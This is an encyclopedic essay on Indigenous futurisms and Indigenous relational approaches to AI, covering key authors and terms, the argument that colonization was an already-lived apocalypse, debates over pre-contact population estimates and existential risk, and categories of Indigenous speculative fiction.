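# Indigenous futurisms and Indigenous relational approaches to AI

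## The people, works and terms behind the subject

Indigenous futurisms are stories, artworks and scholarship in which Indigenous people imagine the future. Many begin from the premise that colonization was an apocalypse and that the peoples who survived it live in its aftermath. In a newer body of work, closer to computing, Indigenous authors look to their own nations' kinship systems, rules of conduct and care for land to work out what relationship people should have with artificial intelligence (AI).

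Indigenous futurisms and Indigenous relational approaches to AI overlap. When a group of Indigenous researchers met in Hawaiʻi in 2019 to discuss AI, their reading list included novels by Ambelin Kwaymullina, a Palyku writer from Australia, and stories by Drew Hayden Taylor, an Ojibway writer from Canada, as well as online courses on AI and machine learning.

### The authors

Grace Dillon, who coined the term "Indigenous futurisms", is an Anishinaabe cultural critic of partly European descent and a professor of Indigenous Nations Studies at Portland State University in Oregon. Her *Walking the Clouds* (2012) was the first anthology of Indigenous science fiction. In *Taking the Fiction Out of Science Fiction* (Dillon and Neves, 2021), an interview with the artist Pedro Neves Marques, she explains that her nations, Bay Mills in Michigan and Garden River in Ontario, belong together despite the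 US-Canada border between them. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher at the University of Michigan who works on environmental justice, brought the idea that Indigenous peoples have already survived an apocalypse into academic debate about climate change.

Jason Edward Lewis, a digital media artist and professor at Concordia University in Montreal, is the name that appears most often on the AI side. He is Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan. Lewis (2020) writes in *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* that he was adopted as an infant, grew up in northern California, and has been reconnecting with Hawaiian culture since 2014. He wrote an earlier essay, *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), with Noelani Arista, a Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian) historian from Oʻahu who works with Hawaiian-language archives; Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist;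 and Suzanne Kite, an Oglála Lakȟóta performance artist and composer. These three co-authors each wrote a part in the first person, drawing on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought respectively.

Angie Abdilla is a designer from the Trawlwoolway, one of the palawa (Aboriginal Tasmanian) peoples, and founded the Australian consultancy Old Ways, New. Hēmi Whaanga is a Māori linguist at Massey University in Aotearoa New Zealand. His essay in the position paper discusses whether AI is a revolution or a new colonizer. He later planned a larger research programme with Lewis.

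### Whom the word "Indigenous" covers

No body in the United Nations system has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". *Who are indigenous peoples?*, a UN factsheet for the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, lists seven criteria instead. Individuals identify themselves as Indigenous and their community accepts them as members. The people have historical continuity with societies that existed before colonization or settlement, and a strong link to a territory and its natural resources. They have distinct social, economic or political systems, and a distinct language, culture and beliefs. They are not the dominant part of society, and they are resolved to maintain their ancestral environments and systems as a distinct people. The factsheet's examples include the Lakota, the Maya, the Inuit, the Saami of northern Europe, the Aboriginal peoples and Torres Strait Islanders of Australia,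 and the Māori.

Self-identification is the main criterion for who counts as Indigenous, but the group must also recognize the person as a member. *Indigenous Peoples*, a page from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), also gives both criteria and puts the emphasis on self-identification.

Authors who work on AI have adapted these criteria in ways that affect borderline cases. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) cite the UN but use only four of the criteria: continuity with societies older than the arrival of European colonizers, lasting links to territory, distinct systems, and distinct languages and cultures. They omit self-identification and add the word "European". That wording suits the Americas, Australia and the Pacific, where most of their collaborators live. It fits the Basques less well because they are European, yet the 2019 workshops included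 Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar.

A more serious dispute concerns whether "Indigenous" includes Black people. Lou Cornum, a Diné writer, has argued that authors often use the word in a way that implicitly excludes them, either by denying that they can be Indigenous or by never raising the matter. In *Writing Toward a Definition of Indigenous Futurism*, the Métis writer Chelsea Vowel accepts this criticism and refuses to exclude Black people. She takes seriously forms of belonging that do not depend on sovereignty over an ancestral territory. Her position is in tension with the criterion of a strong link to territory, because slavery cut that link for the ancestors of many Black Americans.

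Because the category "Indigenous" is so broad, Lewis and his co-authors insist that there is no single Indigenous view of AI or of the future. They hold that a people's ways of knowing grow out of a particular territory and teach its members how to live there, so peoples from very different places have no reason to arrive at one doctrine. They also point out that scholars have merged many peoples' practices into one generic tradition, and they regard this as a form of violence against Indigenous thought. Dillon uses the plural "futurisms" for a similar reason. She modelled its "s" on the final "s" in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. By her account, winning that letter took about three decades of struggle.

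People within the same nation also disagree. Pechawis argues for treating AI as kin, but he expects that many Cree people would flatly refuse, and he writes that he speaks only for himself. Lewis and colleagues sometimes generalize, finding that Indigenous thought in North America and Oceania tends to put relationships first. But that claim describes a tendency in two regions, and a Hawaiian historian's account of AI is not evidence of what Lakota or Māori people think.

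### Terms

Speculative fiction covers stories that depart from the world as their readers know it, such as science fiction, fantasy and alternative history. Dillon wrote in an essay for Grist (2021) that the practice is very old among Native peoples, who have always looked at the heavens and told stories about what they saw there. Vowel is warier of the label. A story that outsiders call fantasy may be, to the person telling it, a true account of the world. For example, IMDb lists *The Cave*, a short film by the Tsilhqot'in director Helen Haig-Brown, as science fiction, although Haig-Brown was retelling a traditional story she got from her great-uncle.

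A relational approach starts from relationships and the duties they carry. Someone who reasons this way about AI asks what a machine, its makers and the people around it owe one another. In the more familiar Western approach to ethics, which starts from the properties of separate individuals, one would ask whether the machine is conscious, or intelligent enough to count morally. In relational approaches, "kin" means all those, human or not, to whom a person has reciprocal duties within a particular people's system of relations.

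In the story that Arista tells, the taro plant grew from the body of the Hawaiian people's elder brother. Hawaiians therefore refrain from arguing at meals when poi, a paste of pounded taro, is present. This duty comes from their kinship with taro and doesn't depend on what taro can feel, or whether it can feel at all. Dillon and Neves touch on another such duty, from a novel by the Anishinaabe writer Waubgeshig Rice. In a community cut off from the outside world, whoever kills a moose shares the meat with everyone, and the elders receive theirs first.

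Protocol means a community's rules for beginning, keeping and changing relationships, and for doing things properly. It covers both formal ceremony and the way a grandchild behaves towards a grandparent, and each nation, often each community, has its own. In computing, a protocol is a standard for exchanging data between machines, and in a laboratory it is the written procedure for an experiment. Lewis and his co-authors use this overlap deliberately. They argue that a technical standard also contains assumptions about proper behaviour, such as what counts as data or as a successful transaction, and that its designers could choose those assumptions openly.

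The remaining two terms come from outside Indigenous scholarship. In AI safety, the alignment target is whatever researchers mean to align a system to, such as an instruction, one person's preferences or a set of values. The standard version in robotics is simple, and Abdilla and Fitch (2017) describe it in *Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Pattern Thinking*. An agent is given an objective function, a rule that scores results with a number, and takes the actions likely to raise its score over time. Someone still has to decide what the function should reward, however good the agent becomes at raising the score.

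An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The latter includes futures where people survive but can never recover, for example under a tyranny that nobody can end. Because the definition refers to humanity as a whole, the destruction of one people does not meet it, even if that destruction is total. Writers whose own nations were nearly destroyed have reason to examine closely what the definition leaves out.

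### From 2003 to 2026

Indigenous futurisms are indebted to Afrofuturism, the art and thought about technology and the future that grew out of the African diaspora. Vowel names the musician Sun Ra and the novelists Octavia Butler and Samuel R. Delany among the pioneers.

That debt also helps to date the term, which some sources place in 2003 and others in 2012. *A Mothership Connection* (2018), from the Minneapolis arts site MPLSART, repeats the common belief that the term first appeared in *Walking the Clouds*, the 2012 anthology that made it widely known. But Dillon writes in her Grist essay that she coined it in 2003, while she was editing the anthology. In the interview with Neves Marques, she adds that she meant it as an homage to the scholar Alondra Nelson, who had edited an issue of the journal *Social Text* on Afrofuturism in 2002.

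The evidence for 2003 is Dillon's recollection eighteen years later, and she may have misremembered a smaller point. She recalls moving from the singular "futurism" to the plural after 2012, but the anthology's introduction was already titled "Imagining Indigenous Futurisms". Still, the specific link to Nelson's issue makes 2003 credible, and the later publication date does not contradict it.

The main works and events run as follows.

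- 2003: Dillon coins "Indigenous futurism".
- 2012: Dillon publishes *Walking the Clouds*, with fiction by Indigenous writers from several continents.
- 2017: Abdilla and Fitch ask what Aboriginal pattern thinking, which understands everything through its connections, could offer robotics.
- 2018: *Making Kin with the Machines* appears, with its proposal to find AI a place among a people's relations.
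- 2019: The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group holds two workshops in Hawaiʻi, in March and May.
- 2020: The working group publishes its position paper, a collection of design guidelines, essays, art, poetry and prototypes.
- 2023: The Abundant Intelligences programme begins, an international research effort under Indigenous leadership to rethink what intelligence means in AI.

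Personal connections link the later entries. Arista and Lewis had already run video game workshops in Honolulu when she sent him the call for an essay competition on "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Their response, *Making Kin with the Machines*, was one of ten winners. When CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, invited proposals for workshops on AI and society, Arista suggested two collaborators. One was Abdilla, whose paper with Robert Fitch, a non-Indigenous roboticist at the University of Sydney, had resulted from a one-day robotics workshop for twenty Indigenous schoolchildren. The other was ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a Kanaka Maoli researcher at Oxford who works on neuroscience and machine learning.

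The group met in Hawaiʻi because three of its founders had connections there. The discussion lasted twenty months. Davidson (2020), who announced the position paper for CIFAR, writes that it included people from Anishinaabe, Cree, Crow, Coquille, Māori, Mohawk, Samoan and other communities. The authors regard the 2017 and 2018 papers as two of many possible starting points. This modesty is justified, because several participants had worked with Indigenous languages and digital media for years before they were brought together to discuss AI.

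The work has since spread to more places. Abdilla organized an incubator in Australia in March 2021, and ANAT, an Australian arts organization that supported it, reports a third workshop in Meanjin (Brisbane) during an electronic art symposium in 2024. The original working group now directs readers to Abundant Intelligences for news. In Aotearoa, the University of Waikato's *Indigenous AI*, a page of resources with items from as late as 2026, has a section for Abundant Intelligences' local research groups, called "pods".

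The same page gives some idea of what occupies people in 2026. It includes a 2025 systematic review of research on Indigenous peoples and AI, a sign that the literature has grown, and a communiqué on AI from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, whose subject is Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control how others collect, hold and use data by and about them. A 2026 article by the Aboriginal scholars Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell has the words "No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility" in its title. The newer items deal more with who controls the data and who answers for the harm than with whether a machine can be a relative, though one university's reading list is thin evidence for a whole field.

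## The argument that the apocalypse has already happened

People who talk about the end of the world usually mean something that has yet to happen. Many Indigenous writers mean something that happened to their own nations. The Varsity's *Post-apocalypse 101* (2021) quotes the Haudenosaunee writer Alicia Elliott, for whom the world her people knew ended "the moment colonialism started to creep across these lands". Scholars from several nations have built an argument on this idea. They differ over the details, but the main steps are these:

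1. A world is more than the people alive in it. It includes their land and their relations with its plants and animals, their language, and the law by which they govern themselves. An apocalypse destroys most of this within a short time.
2. Colonization did that to many Indigenous peoples.
3. Those peoples have therefore been through an apocalypse, and their members today live in its aftermath.
4. So anyone who places the end of the world wholly in the future is talking about some particular world, and not about everyone's.

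Some authors add that such talk is harmful because it hides who ended the earlier worlds and leaves out the people who know what it is like to live afterwards.

The second premise rests on historical evidence, but most of the disagreement is about the first, which is a decision about what to call a world. Someone who believes the world ends only when the last human dies can accept every fact about colonization and still reject the conclusion.

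### What colonization destroyed

In *Telling and Writing the End of the World*, published by Open Book, the Anishinaabe novelist Waubgeshig Rice writes that one community's world ended. The new authorities cut down the trees on the mainland for profit and kept the territory permanently. Over the following years they came onto the community's island, took the children, punished adults for practising ceremony, and brought alcohol. Rice's grandmother thought it important that her family recognize this as a turning point in the continent's history.

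Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) gives the fullest account of what else disappeared. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present period, in which human activity dominates the Earth's systems. Whyte starts from the premise that Indigenous peoples have already been through what many people dread most about climate change, such as ecosystem collapse, economic crash, relocation and cultural breakdown.

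Whyte's own nation, the Potawatomi, is an example. Forced relocation in the nineteenth century moved Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate was different and they were cut off from the species they had lived with. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer describes today's climate crisis as a second round of forced adaptation. Whyte also reports a comparison from his conversations with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes. When a people loses all local access to a plant or animal that mattered to its culture or economy, the effect on that people is comparable to the species' extinction, even if the species survives elsewhere.

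The destruction of law is harder for an outsider to see, so Whyte describes the seasonal round by which Anishinaabe societies governed themselves before US settlers arrived. Authority moved among clans, lodges, families, bands and villages over the year as ecosystems changed, and people made alliances by becoming kin. The settlers arrived assuming they already had title to the land. They made laws to end the seasonal round, saw no need to become anybody's kin, and dismissed women as leaders. A people can lose its means of making decisions together even if many of its members survive.

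Whyte also quotes Heather Davis and the Métis scholar Zoe Todd, who compare colonialism to a seismic shockwave that destroyed, in quick succession, legal orders, languages and the stories attached to places. They put the human loss in the Americas at 50 million.

### How many people died

That figure is close to the best-known recent estimate. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), the geographers Koch, Brierley and colleagues calculated that the population of the Americas fell from 60.5 million in 1492 to about six million in 1600, a decline of 54.5 million, or 90 per cent. They wanted to know whether forest regrowth on abandoned fields had drawn enough carbon dioxide out of the air to cool the planet.

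They did no new counting. They collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, combined each estimate for one region with each estimate for the others, and took the middle of the resulting totals. Half of these totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. The estimates that went in were very far apart:

| Region | Lowest estimate for 1492 (millions) | Highest estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
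| Mexico | under 3 | over 52 |
| Inca territory | 4.1 | 43.8 |
| Amazonia | 1 | 20 |
| United States and Canada | 0.9 | 18 |
| Central America | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| Hispaniola, in the Caribbean | 0.06 | 8 |
| Venezuela, Uruguay, Paraguay and the rest of Argentina | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The lowest regional estimates of the population of the Americas before European contact add up to about 11 million, and the highest to almost 160 million. Single estimates for the whole hemisphere vary just as widely, and Smith (2019) lists totals from 8.4 million (Alfred Kroeber, 1939) to 145 million (Henry Dobyns, 1988).

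Koch and colleagues state that they did not judge the quality of the earlier studies, so their range shows how much scholars have disagreed, not how close the middle figure is to the truth. An ancient historian makes this criticism at length in Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025). He points out that low guesses can't go below the number of people found in later counts, while high guesses have no upper limit, so any average drifts upwards. The numbers for Amazonia come from two rival theories, one that people farmed large areas and the other that they mostly hunted, fished and kept small gardens. A figure halfway between is more likely to be wrong than either. He concludes that the total remains in dispute within a factor of twenty.

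In *Numbers From Nowhere*, Henige criticizes the high counts more harshly, calling their data meager and often demonstrably wrong. Scholars have come somewhat closer to agreement on the population north of the Rio Grande. Thornton (2005) reports estimates ranging from about two million to his own figure of slightly more than seven million, and says most scholars find Dobyns's numbers excessive.

The figure for 1600 is also weak. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates from after the epidemics, too few for their method, so they used the median of a few totals for the hemisphere. They describe the 54.5 million as deaths, but it is the difference between two population figures and leaves out everyone who was born after 1492 and died before 1600. If six million is right for 1600, the percentage lost depends almost entirely on the starting figure. The loss is 29 per cent with Kroeber's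 total and 94 per cent with Dobyns's 112 million.

Geneticists have tried to estimate the population loss from DNA instead of written records. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* reports an average fall of about 90 per cent over the last twenty generations, ranging from 59 per cent on the Pacific coast to over 99 per cent among Uto-Aztecan groups in Mexico. The match with Koch's 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because these studies measure effective population size, roughly the number of parents needed to explain the genetic variety in a sample, which can be far below the number of people alive. An earlier analysis of DNA inherited through mothers, summarized in *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, found a fall of only about half.

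Genetic evidence has lowered estimates of the Caribbean's population before European contact. According to *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together had an effective population of at most 8,150 in the generations before the sampled individuals lived. The actual population was probably no more than ten times larger, or about 80,000. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas had reported four million people on Hispaniola alone.

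Ice core evidence supports a large population collapse but doesn't establish its size. King, Bauska and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, measured a gradual fall in carbon dioxide between 1516 and 1670. They argue that a sudden dip around 1610 in an older record, which other researchers had linked to the depopulation, is probably an artefact of a few bad data points. The gradual fall fits models in which people abandoned large areas of land in the Americas. But those models assume about seven hectares of used land per person, while Koch and colleagues estimate one. The models that don't fit assume similar population losses. The ice cores are therefore better evidence of how much land went out of use than of how many people had worked it. Natural cooling may also explain part of the fall in carbon dioxide.

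Koch and colleagues attribute most of these deaths to epidemics, which may complicate the claim that colonization caused them. They count at least eight major diseases, and if each new one kills 30 per cent of those left alive, only about 6 per cent remain after the eighth. But they add that war, slavery, forced relocation and famine also killed people and probably made the diseases deadlier, since the hungry and displaced had nobody to nurse them. Some of the decline may have had nothing to do with Europeans. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* (Robinson, Bocinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports that radiocarbon dates from in and around the region suggest widespread population collapses between 1300 and 1600. Nearly two centuries of that period came before Columbus.

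The apocalypse argument depends less on estimates for the whole hemisphere than the dispute suggests, because its second premise is about particular peoples. Local figures are sometimes much firmer. Koch and colleagues cite an archaeological study of the Jemez province, in the southwestern United States, which found that the population fell by 87 per cent between 1541 and 1640. That was the end of a world for the people of Jemez, whether the Americas had 10 million inhabitants or 100 million before European contact. Even Kroeber's figure of 29 per cent is close to the low end of the range for the Black Death in Europe. Much of what Rice and Whyte describe also happened centuries after 1600, to descendants of the epidemics' survivors. Book and Sword suggests that people often argue about the numbers to avoid talking about particular events, which are mostly well known and "pretty horrible".

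### Three versions of the argument

Grace Dillon applies the argument to literature. She uses the category "Native apocalypse" for stories that treat colonization as a world-ending event already lived through, and in *Walking the Clouds* she described Indigenous people as living after it. The literary scholar Conrad Scott built on her work and found, according to Whyte, that Indigenous literature tends to narrate an ongoing crisis, while other fiction narrates a coming one. Dillon has since written that the stories are about persistence, adaptation and flourishing rather than mere survival. Her category shows how writers have used the premise, but it doesn't establish whether the premise is good history.

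Lawrence Gross, an Anishinaabe scholar who writes mainly about the Anishinaabeg of Minnesota, argues that they saw the end of their world early in the twentieth century and then suffered what he calls postapocalypse stress syndrome. The name recalls post-traumatic stress disorder, a diagnosis for individuals, but Gross applies his term to a whole society. He also asks how Anishinaabe values are helping people to rebuild.

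His date is long after 1492 and some three centuries after the great epidemics further south, but it is close to the lowest point of the Indigenous population in North America, which Dobyns placed in the 1930s. Elliott, by contrast, holds that the world ended as soon as colonialism began. The argument doesn't require a single date, since different peoples lost their land and their governments at different times, but "the apocalypse" is then shorthand for many separate endings.

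Whyte focuses less on an ending than on how the present looks from the past. He first developed this version of the argument for conservation. In *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now*, Whyte (2016) asks whether Indigenous peoples share other environmentalists' dread of a future in which species have died out, and answers that the resemblance between their concerns is superficial. Indigenous conservationists tend to work for particular plants and animals whose lives have been bound up with a community's for generations, and the destruction they face is already here.

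In the 2018 essay, Whyte asks what Anishinaabe people from the early years of the United States would think if they could see how their descendants live now. Some communities are in Oklahoma or Kansas. Most US citizens have never heard of the Anishinaabe, and schools in the Great Lakes region teach little or nothing about them. The descendants are poorer and less healthy than their neighbours, and they have less power to protect the land, trade, or obtain meaningful political representation. Whyte thinks the ancestors would take this for dystopian science fiction, a portrait of their society with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". In the For The Wild interview *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*, he says they would find it as extreme as many Hollywood films.

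Whyte thinks they would be most troubled by the loss of women's power, the lack of consent and trust between peoples, and how little anyone considers nonhuman beings. The missing species and ceremonies, he thinks, would trouble them less.

Nobody can verify how the ancestors would see the present, and Whyte calls his essay speculative. He says that the historical sources are limited and often biased, and he denies that the ancestors were free of sexism or other faults. Another Anishinaabe thinker could imagine them noticing something else first. The evidence in the thought experiment is the list of present conditions, which does not depend on what the ancestors would think. The ancestors provide the standard of comparison. People who fear the future generally compare it with a present they find tolerable, and Whyte argues that the present is tolerable only for some.

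Gross and Whyte differ on whether the harm is over. Gross describes a stress syndrome, which is the after-effect of something that has ended, and a society recovers from it by rebuilding. In Whyte's account the domination continues, and people suffer from what is being done to them now as well as from what happened to their grandparents. Both accounts can be true, but their relative weight affects what recovery requires. It depends mostly on reviving a people's own values and institutions if Gross is closer to the truth, while much of it depends on others giving back land and authority if Whyte is.

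In all of these versions, climate change still harms people who have already lost a world. Whyte quotes Sheila Watt-Cloutier, an Inuk leader and former chair of the Inuit Circumpolar Council, who calls it "yet another rapid assault" on a way of life still dealing with the earlier ones.

### Whose world is expected to end

The fourth premise challenges a large literature on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse. Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, examine that literature in international relations, the social sciences and popular culture, and ask whose world is expected to end. They call its visions white and contrast them with the futurisms of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. By putting "the" in quotation marks in their title, they also question the assumptions that there is only one world and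 that no world has ended before.

Whyte reports that Mitchell had already made a narrower version of this criticism. Researchers who study extinction count species, so when colonialism breaks a people's relationship with an animal that still lives somewhere, their method leaves out the kind of loss Hardison described.

Other writers have objected to the word "we". *Difference in the Anthropocene* (Zahara, 2017), a response to one of Whyte's lectures, takes up his warning against the supposed universalism of writing on the Anthropocene, which presents humanity as a whole as both damaging the planet and endangered by it. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, by a writer who works in the climate justice movement, replies that a few white men from a few nations made nearly all the decisions that led here, and that the writer's own family and colleagues grew up in worlds that were already broken.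 *Whose Apocalypse?* describes popular apocalyptic stories as a form of "white property", because the people who tell them claim the idea of the world's end for themselves.

These criticisms contain at least two claims, the first better supported than the second. The first is that writers about the end of the world often generalize from the position of people for whom things have so far gone well. The examples that Whyte and the others collect support this, especially for climate fiction and writing on the Anthropocene. The second is that the literature exists to secure a future for white people in particular. This is a claim about the motives of a whole field, and showing that its writers have a blind spot does not prove it. A researcher may overlook the history of the Potawatomi and still want to prevent a pandemic for everyone, including Potawatomi people.

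Political theorists also disagree about whether apocalyptic language does any good. *Apocalypse from Below* describes a long tradition of suspicion. Liberals in the mid-twentieth century associated such language with totalitarian states, and environmental thinkers, including Mitchell and Chaudhury, have linked it to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis. In the past decade, other theorists have tried to reclaim apocalyptic language. The sceptics' objection fits the Indigenous argument poorly, because someone who says that the apocalypse has already happened is not using a coming emergency to justify harsh measures.

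### Extinction and the loss of a people's world

The concept of existential risk is the most exact form of the idea that the worst is still ahead. Because the concept concerns humanity as a whole, the colonization of the Americas does not qualify as an existential catastrophe, however many people died.

People draw the line at extinction for a serious reason. When one people's world ends, some usually survive and may have children and rebuild, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. Derek Parfit made the classic version of this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the second and third is much greater than that between the first two, because only the third removes all the generations that might have followed.

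The apocalypse argument itself supports the distinction between the end of a people's world and human extinction, because the people who make it speak as survivors. Gross, whom Whyte quotes, writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse". In the claim "our world has already ended", "world" means a people's whole way of living, while a researcher who worries about extinction means the human species. It therefore doesn't follow that human extinction would be nothing new. Extinction would also end every Indigenous people, along with whatever they have rebuilt, so they have as much reason as anyone to prevent it.

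Some nations did not survive, though. Book and Sword mentions islands whose entire populations disappeared, either because colonizers killed or kidnapped the inhabitants or because the last of them left by canoe and married into other nations. No descendants of those peoples write as members of their nation. The literature on Native apocalypse comes from nations that survived, so it is not good evidence that nations generally do.

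A second reply is that people can survive and still be dominated so completely that they no longer decide anything about their own future. Existential-risk researchers already accept this for humanity, since their definition covers permanent tyranny as well as extinction. What Whyte calls curtailed collective agency is the same kind of loss for one people. If humanity would lose something enormous by living on under such a tyranny, the survival of many Anishinaabe is no good reason to think that they lost little.

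The first of two remaining differences is permanence, and Whyte's own example counts partly against the reply. The Menominee, whose homeland is also in the Great Lakes region, once moved through some ten million acres, but US colonization left them with a reservation about fifty times smaller. In the twentieth century, the US ended its government-to-government relationship with the tribe. But the Menominee had set up a timber business in 1856 that could last on the smaller area, and their forest is still diverse and productive. Leaders such as Ada Deer and Verna Fowler worked to regain US recognition of the nation's sovereignty and to build institutions, including a college. Domination severely limited the Menominee's future but did not end it. Other losses are permanent, such as the extinction of a species or the death of a language that nobody had recorded.

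The other difference is scope, where critics of the definition have a stronger case. "Humanity's potential" is a single total. If one people loses its law and language for good while others prosper, the total may hardly change, or may even rise. A rich and lasting civilization in which no Indigenous nation governed itself would not count as an existential catastrophe, so someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would have no objection to it. Mitchell and Chaudhury's question about whose world is at stake applies directly to this case. The objection from survivors shows that extinction is a distinct loss and, on Parfit's reasoning, a greater one, but not that preventing extinction is enough.

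The comparison is closest in debates about AI, where safety researchers fear not only extinction but also a future in which people survive while AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can take back control. Whyte describes something similar from personal experience in writing about Anishinaabe life under US rule. One large difference is that Deer and Fowler could appeal to the laws and consciences of other human beings, who sometimes gave way, whereas people who had lost control to an AI system might have nobody to persuade.

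## How Indigenous speculative fiction imagines time, contact and machines

Novelists can take colonization as an apocalypse for their premise and work out what plot follows, without having to defend the claim as scholars do. Dillon sorted such fiction into five categories for *Walking the Clouds*: Native slipstream, contact, Indigenous science and sustainability, Native apocalypse, and biskaabiiyang, which means "returning to ourselves" in Anishinaabemowin, the Anishinaabe language. In Dillon and Neves's interview, she explains that she based the categories on writers' answers when she asked how they defined science and what they found science-fictional in their own work. She regards the categories as flexible, and many stories fit more than one.

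### Five categories of story

In Native slipstream, time and space flow together like currents in one stream, so a character can be in several times at once. Sherman Alexie, a Spokane and Coeur d'Alene writer, does this in his novel *Flight*. Its narrator, a teenager called Zits who has run away from a series of foster homes, stands in a Seattle bank and considers killing the people in it. The Varsity describes how his childhood intrudes on him there. He becomes the boy who lived in each foster home more than he remembers living there. Unlike the hero of a standard time-travel story, who picks a date, goes there in a machine and worries about changing history, Zits has no machine and can't choose the date. He changes the present by deciding against the killing.

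Dillon connects this way of writing with the Anishinaabemowin word *kobade*, which she explains as a spiral of connections between generations, in which people from the past and the future are beside a person now. She contrasts it with extrapolation, a method she traces to the novelist Robert Heinlein, in which an author extends a trend from the past and present into a plausible future. The result depends on which trend the author chooses, and an author who chooses the growth of industrial technology can easily leave out the peoples it displaced.

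Dillon also looks to physics for support, but she overstates the evidence when she speaks of scientists verifying parallel universes, which are still a hypothesis. Her history of the word "slipstream" is better supported. Critics usually credit the term to Bruce Sterling, who used it in a 1989 column, but she reports that the Anishinaabe writer Gerald Vizenor and the Cherokee writer Diane Glancy were already calling their work slipstream in the 1970s.

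Stories of first contact usually follow the explorers or the defenders of an Earth that has never met anyone like the visitors. In "Men on the Moon", Simon Ortiz, from Acoma Pueblo in New Mexico, shows the explorers from an outsider's point of view. An elder named Faustin watches the 1969 Moon landing on a new television and asks his grandson what the Americans are looking for. His grandson says they are looking for knowledge. Faustin wonders whether they have run out of places to look for it on Earth, and later dreams of a machine monster on the Moon.

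*Take Us to Your Chief* (Taylor, 2016) imagines aliens landing on Earth. In "A Culturally Inappropriate Armageddon", the staff of a small Haudenosaunee radio station broadcast an old recording called "The Calling Song". Aliens had planted such songs among several of Earth's peoples thousands of years earlier. A broadcast would alert the aliens that Earth had developed the technology to transmit, so they could destroy the planet before it became a rival. While the ship approaches, people in Toronto and Ottawa hold welcoming parties and hope for a cure for cancer. Willie Whitefish, an old Anishinaabe man in a seniors' home, expects everyone to die, having read books on the colonization of North America and watched documentaries about the Beothuk and the Caribs.

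Most contact plots create suspense by leaving the visitors' intentions unknown, but Willie thinks he has a precedent for what they will do. Taylor doesn't assume that every contact must follow that precedent. In the collection's title story, which Strange Horizons (2016) reprinted, the aliens are friendly. The chief who negotiates with them would like clean drinking water for the reserve but doubts that even they could get past the government's restrictions, so he sends three beer-drinking friends to their planet as ambassadors.

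Dillon follows Gregory Cajete, a Santa Clara Pueblo scholar, in defining Indigenous science as "knowing how to live in a place sustainably". Much science fiction equates science with the newest machine and treats knowledge as something that keeps accumulating. Dillon's counterexample is *The New Moon's Arms* (2007) by Nalo Hopkinson, a Jamaican-born Canadian novelist. Near the end, after outsiders have exploited the characters' Caribbean home, a grandmother passes her traditional knowledge to her grandson. He goes to school and has things to teach her too, and each can learn from the other without giving up what they already know.

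*The Moons of Palmares*, by Zainab Amadahy, whom The Varsity describes as having African American, Cherokee and Seminole ancestry, among others, is one of Dillon's examples of Native apocalypse. In it, a colonizing power causes an earthquake by mining a planet's moons too heavily. The excerpt in the anthology begins just after the quake, with the planet's Indigenous people moving towards revolution, and most of the plot concerns how the survivors respond.

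Biskaabiiyang means shedding the effects of colonization and recovering ancestral traditions to live by today. Dillon adds that for the Anishinaabe, a woodland people, it also means returning to the woods, which boarding schools taught children to fear. The Cree writer Harold Johnson gives the idea a cyberpunk setting in *Corvus* (2015). Cyberpunk heroes tend to go deeper into the city and its networks, but Johnson's hero climbs into a mechanical raven to glide, discovers that the raven is a person, and is carried home to his people in the mountains.

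### Two novels of survival

*The Marrow Thieves* (2017), by Cherie Dimaline, a Métis writer from Georgian Bay in Ontario, is set after an environmental collapse. Everyone except Indigenous people has lost the ability to dream, and the loss drives them mad. Scientists look for a cure in Indigenous people's bone marrow, and taking it usually kills the person. The government builds "schools" where the marrow is taken and sends recruiters to fill them. Frenchie, a Métis teenager, flees north with a small group from several nations.

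The extraction machinery is futuristic, but Dimaline puts it in a residential school much like those in which Canada held Indigenous children to separate them from their families and languages. When the recruiters capture Minerva, an elder in Frenchie's group, and technicians connect her to the equipment, she sings in her ancestral language, which destroys the machinery and brings down the whole school.

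In *A Bout of Time*, a master's thesis on Dimaline and Rice, Burns (2023) interprets the dreamlessness as an inability to imagine any world outside colonial capitalism. That inability explains why the people who have lost their dreams can think of no remedy except taking more from those they have already robbed.

Taken literally, however, the premise locates a people's gift in their bones. This could uncomfortably remind a reader of blood quantum laws, which Burns herself criticizes and which made tribal citizenship depend on a fixed share of tribal ancestry. Dimaline partly avoids the problem by giving the decisive power to a language, which the young people in the group are eager to learn and can learn from any speaker.

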